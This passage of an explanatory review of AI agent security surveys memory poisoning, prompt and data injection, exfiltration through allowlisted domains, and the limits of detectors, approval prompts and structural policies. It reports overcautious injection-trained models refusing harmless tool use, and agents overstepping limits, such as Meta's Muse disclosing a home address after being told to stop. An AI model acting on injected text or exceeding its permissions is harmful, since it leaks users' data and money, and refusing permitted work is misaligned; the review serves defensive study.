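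The damage was harder to notice under a more complicated rule with five conditions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy barely changed, from 92.5% to 90%, while its wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5%. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably have missed the increase.

The researchers then added a validator that checks each entry before the agent saves it. The validator eliminated the effect in every test except the one with GPT-4o mini under the complicated rule, where 17% of targeted decisions were still wrong. Each check took about 0.02 milliseconds.

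The validator is partly a detector, because it searches for phrases that override policy or deny a group of people, as well as checking where an entry came from and whether outside text is in JSON format. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that rewording could defeat those searches, and they didn't test the validator against attackers who adapt. An outside entry that stated a false account number in valid JSON would pass all the checks. Their theorem that validated writes and a policy gate together prevent lasting harm assumes the hardest part, that the validator rejects every malicious entry.

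### Cases outside laboratories

Security researchers have poisoned the memory of widely used products. Das and colleagues cite demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini, including several by Johann Rehberger, who later defeated Claude Code's auto mode. Most of these attacks remained proofs of concept, and companies soon patched the vulnerabilities behind them. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report from Microsoft's Defender researchers on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", their name for manipulating AI memory for profit.

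Memory is often one stage of a longer attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies and incidents and compared them with the stages of a malware attack, one of which is gaining a lasting foothold through memory. Over three years, attacks on live products grew from three stages to as many as five. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no destructive outbreak in live systems among the sources it reviewed. The evidence shows that real products are vulnerable, but it does not establish how often criminals succeed.

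### Limits on what memory can do

The simplest limit is to save nothing automatically from a session that has read untrusted data. An operator also has to protect stored data that doesn't look like memory. A sandbox that lets a coding agent change anything in the project folder also lets it rewrite an instruction file there, unless the user blocks access to that file. An agent that can edit its own scheduled tasks could add a payee to next month's payments.

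Keeping a source label with each entry preserves more useful information, but it matters how software uses the label. Aegis ranks memories by adding a score for trust to a score for similarity to the question. A trusted entry outranks an otherwise equal untrusted one only if the untrusted entry's advantage in similarity is less than

(trust weight × 0.7) / similarity weight

where 0.7 is the difference between their trust scores. With the product's standard weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit is 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect.

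Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the limit to 0.544. This kept out most of the false statements, but also honest information. When the correct answers themselves came from an untrusted source, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% even without an attack. Karunanidhi suggests instead limiting the share of the context that untrusted memories can fill, but hasn't built such a system.

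Another option is to keep details the user has confirmed in one store and anything the agent learned from outside in another. If the payment tool could take payees only from the confirmed store, the false account number could not reach it, however highly a search ranked the note. The agent could still use the other store to recall a supplier's holiday closing dates. As with any label, the separation fails if the agent can copy an outside note into the confirmed store.

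Expiry dates limit how long a bad entry can do harm, which matters because entries may not fade by themselves. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues found that the attacks' effects declined in four memory systems but continued to appear in around 15% of later tasks in Letta, which loads part of its memory in every session. The expiry period also has to run from the date of the original source. Otherwise, it restarts each time the agent copies the false payee into a new note.

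Users can review a short list of saved preferences, but a database of text fragments is much harder to inspect. Review may not expose the false payee, because "the paper supplier has a new account" looks like an ordinary update. The user would have to contact the supplier to check whether it is true.

The most direct protection for payments is a rule that memory alone can't authorise one. A note may remind the assistant that a bill is due, but the account has to be on the confirmed list or the user has to approve it afresh. A policy gate should enforce this rule, because a rule kept in the agent's context can disappear when software shortens the history. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V4. Summarising the history in one set-up raised rule violations from zero to 13 of 20 runs. In another set-up, which kept only recent messages, the agent broke the rule in all 20 runs.

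### DriftGuard and other detectors

A detector that runs when the agent loads a memory can take into account what the agent is about to do with it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), introduced in November, estimates the risk from each retrieved memory before every action. In the paper's example, which is close to the invoice fraud, an agent booking a flight retrieves one memory that looks suspicious but is harmless, and another that looks routine but leads the agent to send the payment details to an attacker.

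The researchers trained DriftGuard by testing how each memory affected the agent. They paused recorded tasks before an action and ran the rest twice, once with the original memories and once after a model had removed any harmful content from one of them. They repeated each comparison three times and recorded by majority vote whether the change altered the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or made a failed task succeed.

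A small model then learned to predict these four outcomes from the user's request, the task's history and the retrieved memories. In use, DriftGuard takes the highest of the four predicted probabilities as the memory's risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, another model rewrites the memory before the agent acts. Predicting the outcomes avoids having to replay every task.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, DriftGuard caught between 55% and 73% of harmful memories on three benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Claude Opus 5, given examples in its prompt, caught between 40% and 56%. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of memories were harmful, so at these rates roughly four in five alarms would have been false. DriftGuard performed worse on every benchmark when it was not given the task's history, which supports the idea that a memory's risk depends on the situation as well as its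 wording.

The researchers also tested DriftGuard as a working defence against three fixed kinds of attack on each of three other benchmarks. Attack success rates fell from 20–77% to 3–6%. The agents also completed more of their tasks, and the defence added an average of 1.5 seconds per task.

These tests used poisoned memories, so they don't show how much DriftGuard would impair everyday use. It intervened at estimated risks as low as 3% to 9%, and when the researchers set the threshold so low that it rewrote nearly everything, task success collapsed. Pan and colleagues also changed only one memory at a time during training, so DriftGuard may miss harm caused by several memories together. They caution that it may not work against unfamiliar attacks.

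Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how much simpler detectors disrupt ordinary use by testing them on conversations with no attacks. One model screened each message before the agent saved anything, and blocked 0.4% of messages. Another judged each memory when the agent retrieved it, and dropped only 2.2% of the memories it examined. But the agent retrieved ten memories per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind review of 50 sampled drops found good reason for only two.

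These losses had no detectable effect on accuracy. The second detector changed it by +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). Many of the dropped memories may have been irrelevant to the question. Dropping a memory unnecessarily could matter more if it contained the user's instruction not to pay a disputed bill.

### Blocking writes or judging memories

Blocking saves works even when a false note looks ordinary, but it also discards harmless details. Scanning notes as they are written keeps more of those details, but the scan has to classify each note before anyone knows what the agent will use it for. DriftGuard checks notes later, with more context, but still misses some harmful ones. A missed note stays in the store, so the agent could pay a fraudster every month.

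The better choice depends on what a memory entry can affect. Payees rarely change, so asking the user to confirm each new account is little trouble and prevents a serious loss. Confirming every remembered detail, such as a supplier's opening hours or preferred greeting, would be tedious. A detector's occasional mistakes are easier to accept for those entries, as long as software prevents the entries from influencing payments.

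## What structural limits cost users

Confirming a supplier's account once is little trouble, but much of an agent's work is less predictable than paying the same suppliers. Suppose the electricity company bills the user twice and requires a form before it refunds the second payment. The invoice assistant may lack permission to download or return the form because nobody planned for this when setting it up. An agent is valuable largely because it can handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, and every limit rules some of them out. A user whose assistant keeps failing will widen its permissions or turn the limit off, and the limit's test results will then no longer apply to that assistant.

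Many users of Claude Code have loosened its limits. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of command-line users had their own rules allowing shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them automatic approval contributed to the problem. Incident reports leave out the sessions that went well, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

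### Four kinds of cost

The most visible drawback of structural limits is that they make some tasks fail. CaMeL's policies cut the share of banking tasks completed from about two-thirds to 38%, and Progent roughly halved a small model's success on office tasks. Software can often avoid the failure by asking the user instead of refusing, but this interrupts the user. A rule written in advance avoids the interruption, but someone has to write it and update it as suppliers, tools and tasks change.

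Limits also take time and computation. Anthropic says the sandbox in Claude Code adds little delay, but Claude Cowork has to start a full virtual machine. Cowork's first version ran the agent inside that machine, so users couldn't use the product when the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent out and left only code execution inside. Detectors use computation too. Auto mode's judge adds a small number of tokens to each tool call, and Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for those tokens in August.

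### What a 93% approval rate means

Approval prompts are the usual compromise, because they let an agent attempt almost anything as long as the user agrees. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

An approval prompt interrupts the user every time, but it prevents harm only when the user refuses. If people approve out of habit, a dangerous command goes ahead as often as a harmless one, more than nine times in ten.

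A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If a share *q* of prompts is harmful, and the user wrongly refuses a share *f* of the harmless ones and wrongly approves a share *b* of the harmful ones, then

approval rate = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *qb*

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating *b*, the number that matters for safety.

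To measure *b*, researchers have to plant dangerous commands and count how many people approve them. When Anthropic did this, 86.4% of its paid testers approved, not far below the 97% approval rate for ordinary prompts. The testers also became less careful as prompts accumulated, a decline that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, independently proposes as a hypothesis for future research. But Anthropic's testers were working in an artificial environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

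Claude Code's users are far more critical when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figure isn't evidence that they catch security problems. It does suggest that people are attentive when asked about their own goals.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

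Some prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. In 31 of the 290 incident reports, the prompt displayed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) connects this to older research, which found that few people understood permission screens when installing software and that many accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Agents make the problem harder because the information a user needs may not be in the action at all. A payment prompt can accurately display the account number without showing that the number came from a stranger's email.

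Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. According to The Decoder, new users automatically approve all actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so about twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent slightly more often while it works. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each step to watching for trouble. Watching for trouble suits a programmer who can stop an agent before it damages a file, but not someone using an invoice assistant whose payments settle in seconds.

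### "Allow always"

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The agent agreed a price and gave a buyer Robb's home address. Robb knew nothing about the visit when the buyer arrived late at night and the agent replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account (Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, 2026).

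Robb first said he had never agreed to share the address, but then went through the logs with Meta. During set-up, Muse had let him allow either one message or all of them, and he had chosen "allow always". According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, this permission covered automatic messages based on a template that included the pickup address Robb had entered. He expected the agent to check with him before it accepted an offer. Instead, it sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer", as Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* quotes him.

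Meta found no breach of the privacy settings, so the permission control apparently worked as intended. Robb had been thinking about replies to buyers, but a message can also disclose an address, accept a price or assure a stranger that someone is home. One click authorised the software to do all of these. Robb says Meta promised to explain the permission's scope more clearly.

Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα* reports that Muse gave the address to five more people after Robb told it not to and asked friends to test it. If the standing permission was still active, the new instruction was only text in the agent's context, like Summer Yue's request to wait. Revoking the permission would have been safer, but a user has to know which permission to revoke.

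The permission doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Muse also suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item, which Meta acknowledged was the agent's error. Robb lost some privacy, and the surprise also led him to disconnect Muse from most of his apps, which made the agent much less useful to him.

Meta handles purchases more strictly. Meta says Muse asks for approval and shows the exact purchase details each time it reaches a checkout page where the user's payment details are on file, according to Global News' *Loblaw now allows users to buy groceries via Meta's Muse AI*. A similar prompt before the first disclosure of a home address would have interrupted Robb once and probably prevented the visit.

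### The work of writing rules

Robb's click turned one decision into a rule for every later message. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against treating approvals this way in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that permission decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. Someone who approves the same kind of request ten times may be tired of being asked, or may have had good reasons each time that don't apply to the next request.

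Users could instead write rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had a model review the actions. The third group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

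The group with its own rules had the weakest protection. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the model. Judging by the number of rules, this group had 35 members. Together they faced 245 overreaching actions and let 148 (about 60%) through.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and a person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The categories left participants little alternative, because spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that the task required and some that exceeded it. "Never" would have blocked necessary work, and "allow" would have let the overreach through. A rule limited to particular payees or amounts could have separated the two kinds of action, but it would have taken longer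 to write.

The rules didn't save much effort either. Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but five of the 18 actions were outside all four categories and ran automatically, so the rules themselves removed only about two prompts per person. When Yan included the time spent setting the rules, total time was not reliably lower.

In this test, people who approved actions one at a time blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make and nothing else to do, which may explain much of the difference. The three groups also used different interfaces, so the results don't show that writing rules makes people less careful.

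Professionals find rules laborious too. Anthropic calls its sandbox "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at the healthcare company Garner Health had to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, and that the software still rejected commands that combined several steps.

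Software can translate a plain rule such as "never delete anything" into limits on particular tools, but if it labels a tool that deletes files as one that only edits them, the rule won't apply to that tool. Yan had a model label 100 unfamiliar tools by what they could do. Its full set of labels for a tool matched the human reviewers' 69% of the time, and its main label matched 90% of the time. Yan had chosen many of the tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so the model would probably do better on a typical collection.

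### A boundary in place of questions

A firm limit can also make an agent less tiresome to use. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Other users may see a different reduction, because Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well.

Users may make better decisions when they get fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and finds that a system that asks more often can be less safe. Anthropic's figures illustrate how. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and a dangerous one comes near the end. If the software asks about all of them, a tired user has about a 5% chance of refusing the dangerous one. If it asks only about the ten that look riskiest, and those ten have an 80% chance of including the dangerous one, a less tired user who refuses 17% of dangerous commands would stop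 it about 14% of the time. Both chances are low, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* tested simulated reviewers, not people.

A boundary matters more when users can't judge approval prompts. Anthropic considers these prompts workable for Claude Code because most of its users are programmers who can read a shell command. Claude Cowork is for general office work, so Anthropic decided that Cowork users needed a limit that was always on.

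Detectors can also reduce interruptions. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. Some customers still keep prompts for a few kinds of action. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, an exception that would have helped Robb. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

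### Planning around the restrictions

Agents sometimes run into limits that a different plan would have avoided. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the rent and explain a letter from the landlord. With label checks like those in FIDES, opening the letter makes the agent's context untrusted, so the payment then needs approval. An agent that plans for this can pay the rent before opening the letter.

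In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues built on this idea with Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES. Its tool descriptions include the policies that apply to each tool, and the agent can check whether its context is still trusted. Before it opens a hidden piece of untrusted text, it must explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the text, which makes the software treat it as trusted. Software outside the model still checks every call, so a bad plan can waste the user's time but can't relax a policy.

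Endorsement can replace many approvals with one, as when a user endorses an email containing ten tasks instead of approving each action. This also concentrates the risk in that one decision. If the user doesn't notice a malicious eleventh item, endorsing the email authorises that item too. Both successful attacks on Randori got through via endorsements.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made structural defences look worse than they are. Those tests gave the protected agent no help from a user and compared it with an unprotected agent that could act freely. Real products often make an unprotected agent ask before any consequential action, so a fair comparison should count those requests. The researchers propose two measures of autonomy. The first is the total number of approvals needed in the tasks that an agent completes. The second is the share of all tasks it completes with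 at most *k* approvals each:

TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals / all tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate. At *k* = 0, the agent has to work alone. The results below are averages over five runs of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with o3-mini, an old model.

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
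| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The label checks alone removed about a third of the approvals, because the agent had to ask only when a call failed a check. With this model, Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES. With o4-mini it needed far fewer, 19.2 compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

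Prudentia also did well on WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The ordinary agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and site, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with all four models, and no attack succeeded. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. Neither requires the agent to read anything a stranger wrote, so these were nearly ideal conditions for hiding untrusted text.

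The first measure probably understates how often users would face a prompt. It omits failed tasks, in which the agents often repeated actions that the policies had blocked. It also assumes that users approve every legitimate action, and the claim that no attacks succeed assumes that they refuse every malicious one. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that standard. The comparison is with an agent that asks about everything, so the results don't show that Prudentia would interrupt people less than auto mode does.

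### The autonomy tax

Defences that only make an attack less likely also reduce usability. An assistant that asked the user about every false alarm would interrupt many ordinary sessions, and the filter PIGuard nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. Training a model to resist injections avoids both problems in principle, since it adds neither a filter nor questions for the user.

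Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found that such training could stop a model from working as an agent at all. They tested small Llama and Mistral models on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks in March 2026. Models trained with two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign, failed at the first step on roughly 47% to 77% of tasks, compared with about 3% for the original models. At that point the models hadn't read any outside text, so they weren't reacting to anything suspicious. StruQ models mostly produced malformed tool calls, while SecAlign models refused to use their tools. One refused to look for a quarterly report because it supposedly had no access to files.

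| Model | Training | Failed at the first step | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

A failed first step didn't always stop a model from finishing the task. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step more than three-quarters of the time, yet finished nearly as many tasks as the original model. Mistral rarely recovered and usually repeated the failure until it ran out of steps. Li and Zhao's completion rate, in the last column, seems to include runs that ended with a wrong answer, because finished and timed-out runs add up to 100% in every row. The true success rates may therefore be lower.

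Li and Zhao attribute the damage to shortcuts that the models learned in training, such as associating certain words with attacks. In a separate test, the models trained with StruQ and SecAlign refused 25% to 71% of harmless technical passages containing phrases such as "bypass certificate validation". An invoice assistant that relied on the same shortcuts might refuse a supplier's notice about overriding an old payment.

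These results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than those behind current commercial agents. Li and Zhao expect the same shortcuts in larger models but didn't test any. In their tests, Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, left the agent almost as capable as the original Llama, so the loss of capability isn't inevitable. However, adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed that Meta SecAlign still offers little protection against a determined attacker.

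## Harms that structural limits do not cover

A structural limit stops only what its designers described, even if users tolerate its drawbacks and never switch it off. An agent can still cause harm through the actions the limit allows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers both kinds of defence incomplete, because filtering malicious text without limiting an agent's authority treats a symptom, while limiting its authority without considering what influences the agent addresses only part of the cause.

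### The right supplier and the wrong amount

Neither the list of confirmed accounts nor the $2,000 limit stops the agent from paying the paper supplier $1,900 when the user owes $640. The supplier may have padded the invoice, an attacker may have altered it, or the model may have misread it.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, use the term outcome manipulation for attacks in which the agent carries out the user's task but with a result the attacker wanted, such as buying a counterfeit. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker adds actions that the user never requested. Their web agent, Baya, writes its whole program before it opens the website, much as CaMeL does. No attack on the WASP benchmark succeeded against Baya, compared with 16.2% and 25.5% against two ordinary agents. But the researchers designed Baya only to prevent hijacking,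 so this result is not evidence that it would avoid buying a counterfeit.

O'Reilly recommends checking the amount against something other than the invoice. The model may extract a figure from an email, but the policy gate should compare it with a spending limit, a registry of approved vendors and the balance in the company's own records. A recorded order for $640 of paper would show that the $1,900 bill is wrong. But a plumber's bill for an emergency repair may have no earlier record to match, and without one, the other checks can miss a large false bill. O'Reilly's sample policy rejects invoices over $50,000 and sends those over $10,000 to a person, so a false $9,000 bill from an approved vendor would pass. When a decision has no such values to check, O'Reilly relies instead on reversible actions and human review.

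Agents that work through a screen have a similar weakness. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can steer them into a harmful branch of an approved plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which sets limits for each branch in advance. For example, it could forbid visits to other sites in the branch that dismisses a cookie notice. COBRA can enforce these limits only on web requests and on calls through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It can't check an email program that sends mail by another route, or a desktop application that writes straight to disk. Someone also has to list each website's operations. When software drafted these lists, they included every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on one benchmark and 18 of 26 on another.

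### False facts in an honest task

An attacker can also give the agent false information without changing its task. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies injected text that imitates information the agent's tools normally supply, such as the sender of an email. The agent mistakes this text for the tool's own data. The invoice assistant, for example, might conclude that new bank details came from the supplier when they came from the attacker.

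The researchers ran 108 of these attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. The percentages are consistent with one attempt per attack.

| Defence | How it works | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training only | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier scans incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
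| IsolateGPT | The agent plans first, then follows the plan | 40.7% |
| Random identifiers | Data fields get names an outsider can't predict | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | The planner never reads untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | Labels restrict the use of untrusted values | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules check each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Labels also track indirect influence | 0% |

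Ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in the same tests, so testing only those attacks would have made every defence look excellent. The detectors did worst on false data because the agent's actions still suited the user's request. The classifier flagged none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 but identified the real cause in only one, so a person reviewing the other 13 would have received a misleading explanation.

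Structural limits did better, but they differed widely in how many harmless tasks the agent could still complete. Progent more than halved the attacks' success rate because some of its rules restricted the values that the attackers had falsified. The agent still completed 81.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% when undefended. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks. In normal mode, a bug removed labels from some untrusted values, and the researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

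Approval prompts gave little protection in real products. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, asked for permission to click without identifying what it would click. Three coding agents cited the attacker's false data to justify the commands they proposed, which made the commands look reasonable. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because it labels page elements with random identifiers. In the AgentDojo tests, random identifiers barely affected ordinary work, but they failed when an attacker added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as transactions to total.

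### When the email has to decide

When a user asks an agent to pay an ordinary bill, the user has decided to pay and the invoice supplies the details. But with a request such as "if this email asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar", the sender determines whether the agent acts, and usually the time and title of the entry as well. A rule that kept untrusted data from influencing the action would therefore block the task. Permitting that influence would let a stranger add an invented meeting as easily as a colleague could add a real one, since both emails are untrusted and request the same action. The two emails differ in whether the user would want the meeting, which the labels on the data don't record.

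Designers can still limit how the email affects the agent's actions. Chow and colleagues sort tasks by whether a program can fix the possible actions before the agent reads anything. For the calendar task, the program can contain a single call that adds an entry and invites nobody, while a model without tools answers whether the email asks for a meeting. A stranger could then clutter the calendar but do little else. The possible actions can't be fixed in advance when the user asks the agent to do whatever the boss's email says, or in the earlier request about the landlord's letter.

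How much this matters depends on how common those tasks are. An earlier analysis, cited by Chow and colleagues, found that 81% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, need no language model once the program exists, 19% need one only to interpret text, and none need new actions from untrusted content. Fixing the program in advance can even help with such tasks. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7% for the better of the two ordinary agents, though it took nearly four times as long. But benchmark designers tend to write tasks with a definite goal, whereas people may simply tell an assistant to deal with their inbox.

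Fixing an agent's actions in advance limits the harm only if those actions are fairly harmless. "If this bill looks right, pay it" has the same form as the calendar request, with one possible action and one yes-or-no answer, but a mistaken yes pays an incorrect bill.

The usual response is to ask the user to endorse the email, as Prudentia can. Its developers, Kolluri and colleagues, chose not to offer a similar endorsement for releasing private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation for one blanket decision. Narisetty and colleagues object that endorsement again relies on human judgement, which an attacker can target and which gets worse as users tire of being asked. They know of no principled account of which such tasks can be made secure, and call this the deepest open problem in the field.

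Agents can still complete tasks that rely on outside data while labels restrict them. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to browser agents, reports average completion rates of 92.0% to 98.7% across five models on 15 tasks that depended on data from the page. The pages were harmless, so these rates don't measure whether the agents would recognise false data.

### Harm by text alone

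Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to renew an electricity contract, and hidden instructions on a web page lead the assistant to recommend the worst offer. The assistant calls no tool that changes anything. The user reads the answer, visits the supplier's website and signs a two-year contract. The assistant stays within every limit because the user takes the harmful action on their own authority.

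Narisetty and colleagues point out that defences which check actions do not prevent such cases, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded them from its scope. They expect the problem to grow as agents write more of the text that people act on. The two-year contract could cost the user far more than a single fraudulent payment that a spending cap would stop.

Provenance labels partly address this problem, because software can apply them to answers as well as to tool calls. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies for their tests so that the software also checked the final answer for unsafe data. But a summary of a stranger's document has to derive from that document, so a policy that blocked every such answer would block these summaries altogether. For summaries, a label can only warn the reader. An assistant could mark which statements came from the supplier's own page and link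 to the passages, so that the user could check the ones that matter. The user would still have to do the detection, and may not recognise a false price or notice that a better offer is missing.

Some of the harm is easier to stop if the user then acts through the agent. If the user tells the agent to pay the new supplier, the payment still has to pass the gate, and the unlisted account prompts a further check. If the user pays from a banking app instead, only the bank's own checks apply.

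### What an allowed domain permits

By default, Claude Cowork's virtual machine can contact only the domains on a specific list. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that this helps protect users from prompt injections that send out their data. The list has to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it.

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that data could leave through that permitted domain. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a document containing hidden instructions. The agent then sends one of the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network limit allows the upload because the destination is Anthropic, and no step requires the user's approval. The main demonstration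 used a small Claude model, but a related one succeeded against Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models.

After the disclosure, Anthropic stopped thinking of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and concluded that each entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that domain. Allowing Anthropic's service had also allowed uploads to anyone's account there. An invoice assistant that can reach the user's bank might also be able to add a payee or change the phone number for security alerts, even though its operator meant only to let it pay bills.

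Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the session token issued to that machine. An upload to someone else's account lacks the token, so the proxy rejects it. The check has to run inside the machine because, to the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. More generally, an allowlist is tighter if it names accounts and functions as well as domains.

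Anthropic could have fixed the flaw sooner. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. In the meantime, Anthropic advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions, which PromptArmor considered unreasonable for a product meant for people who aren't programmers.

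### An expired domain on Salesforce's list

An approved destination can also change owners. In the ForcedLeak case, researchers at Noma bought an expired domain that Salesforce's software still trusted. According to Noma's disclosure, reposted as *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), they submitted an enquiry containing hidden instructions through a company's public form for potential customers. The text stayed in the company's database until an employee asked the AI agent to deal with the enquiry. The agent followed both the employee's request and the hidden instructions, and customer data went to the researchers' domain.

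The allowlist worked as written, but a domain on it had a new owner. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September, after Salesforce had recovered the domain and changed its software. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce's agents now send output only to addresses on a trusted list.

The new control is another allowlist, so it too depends on someone maintaining it. Operators can automate regular checks of who owns each domain and give entries expiry dates so that forgotten ones lapse. Ownership checks wouldn't have been enough for the old list, which Noma describes as overly permissive, because it also covered entire hosting services that many unrelated customers share.

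Anthropic notes that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version, but the provider of a remote tool can change the tool's behaviour at any time after approval. Anthropic therefore continually reviews the tools in its own directory, and it advises users to test any others on fake data first.

### A request that the user pasted

In Anthropic's internal exercise in February 2026, an employee received what looked like an ordinary message from a colleague, asking "can you run this for me?", with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Because the pasted prompt counted as the user's own instructions, the attacker didn't have to get around any separation between those instructions and untrusted data. The credentials were stolen in 24 of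 25 runs, but every run used this one prompt, so the result can't be generalised to all pasted requests.

A detector that compares actions with the user's request would not flag the theft, because the request included it. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too.

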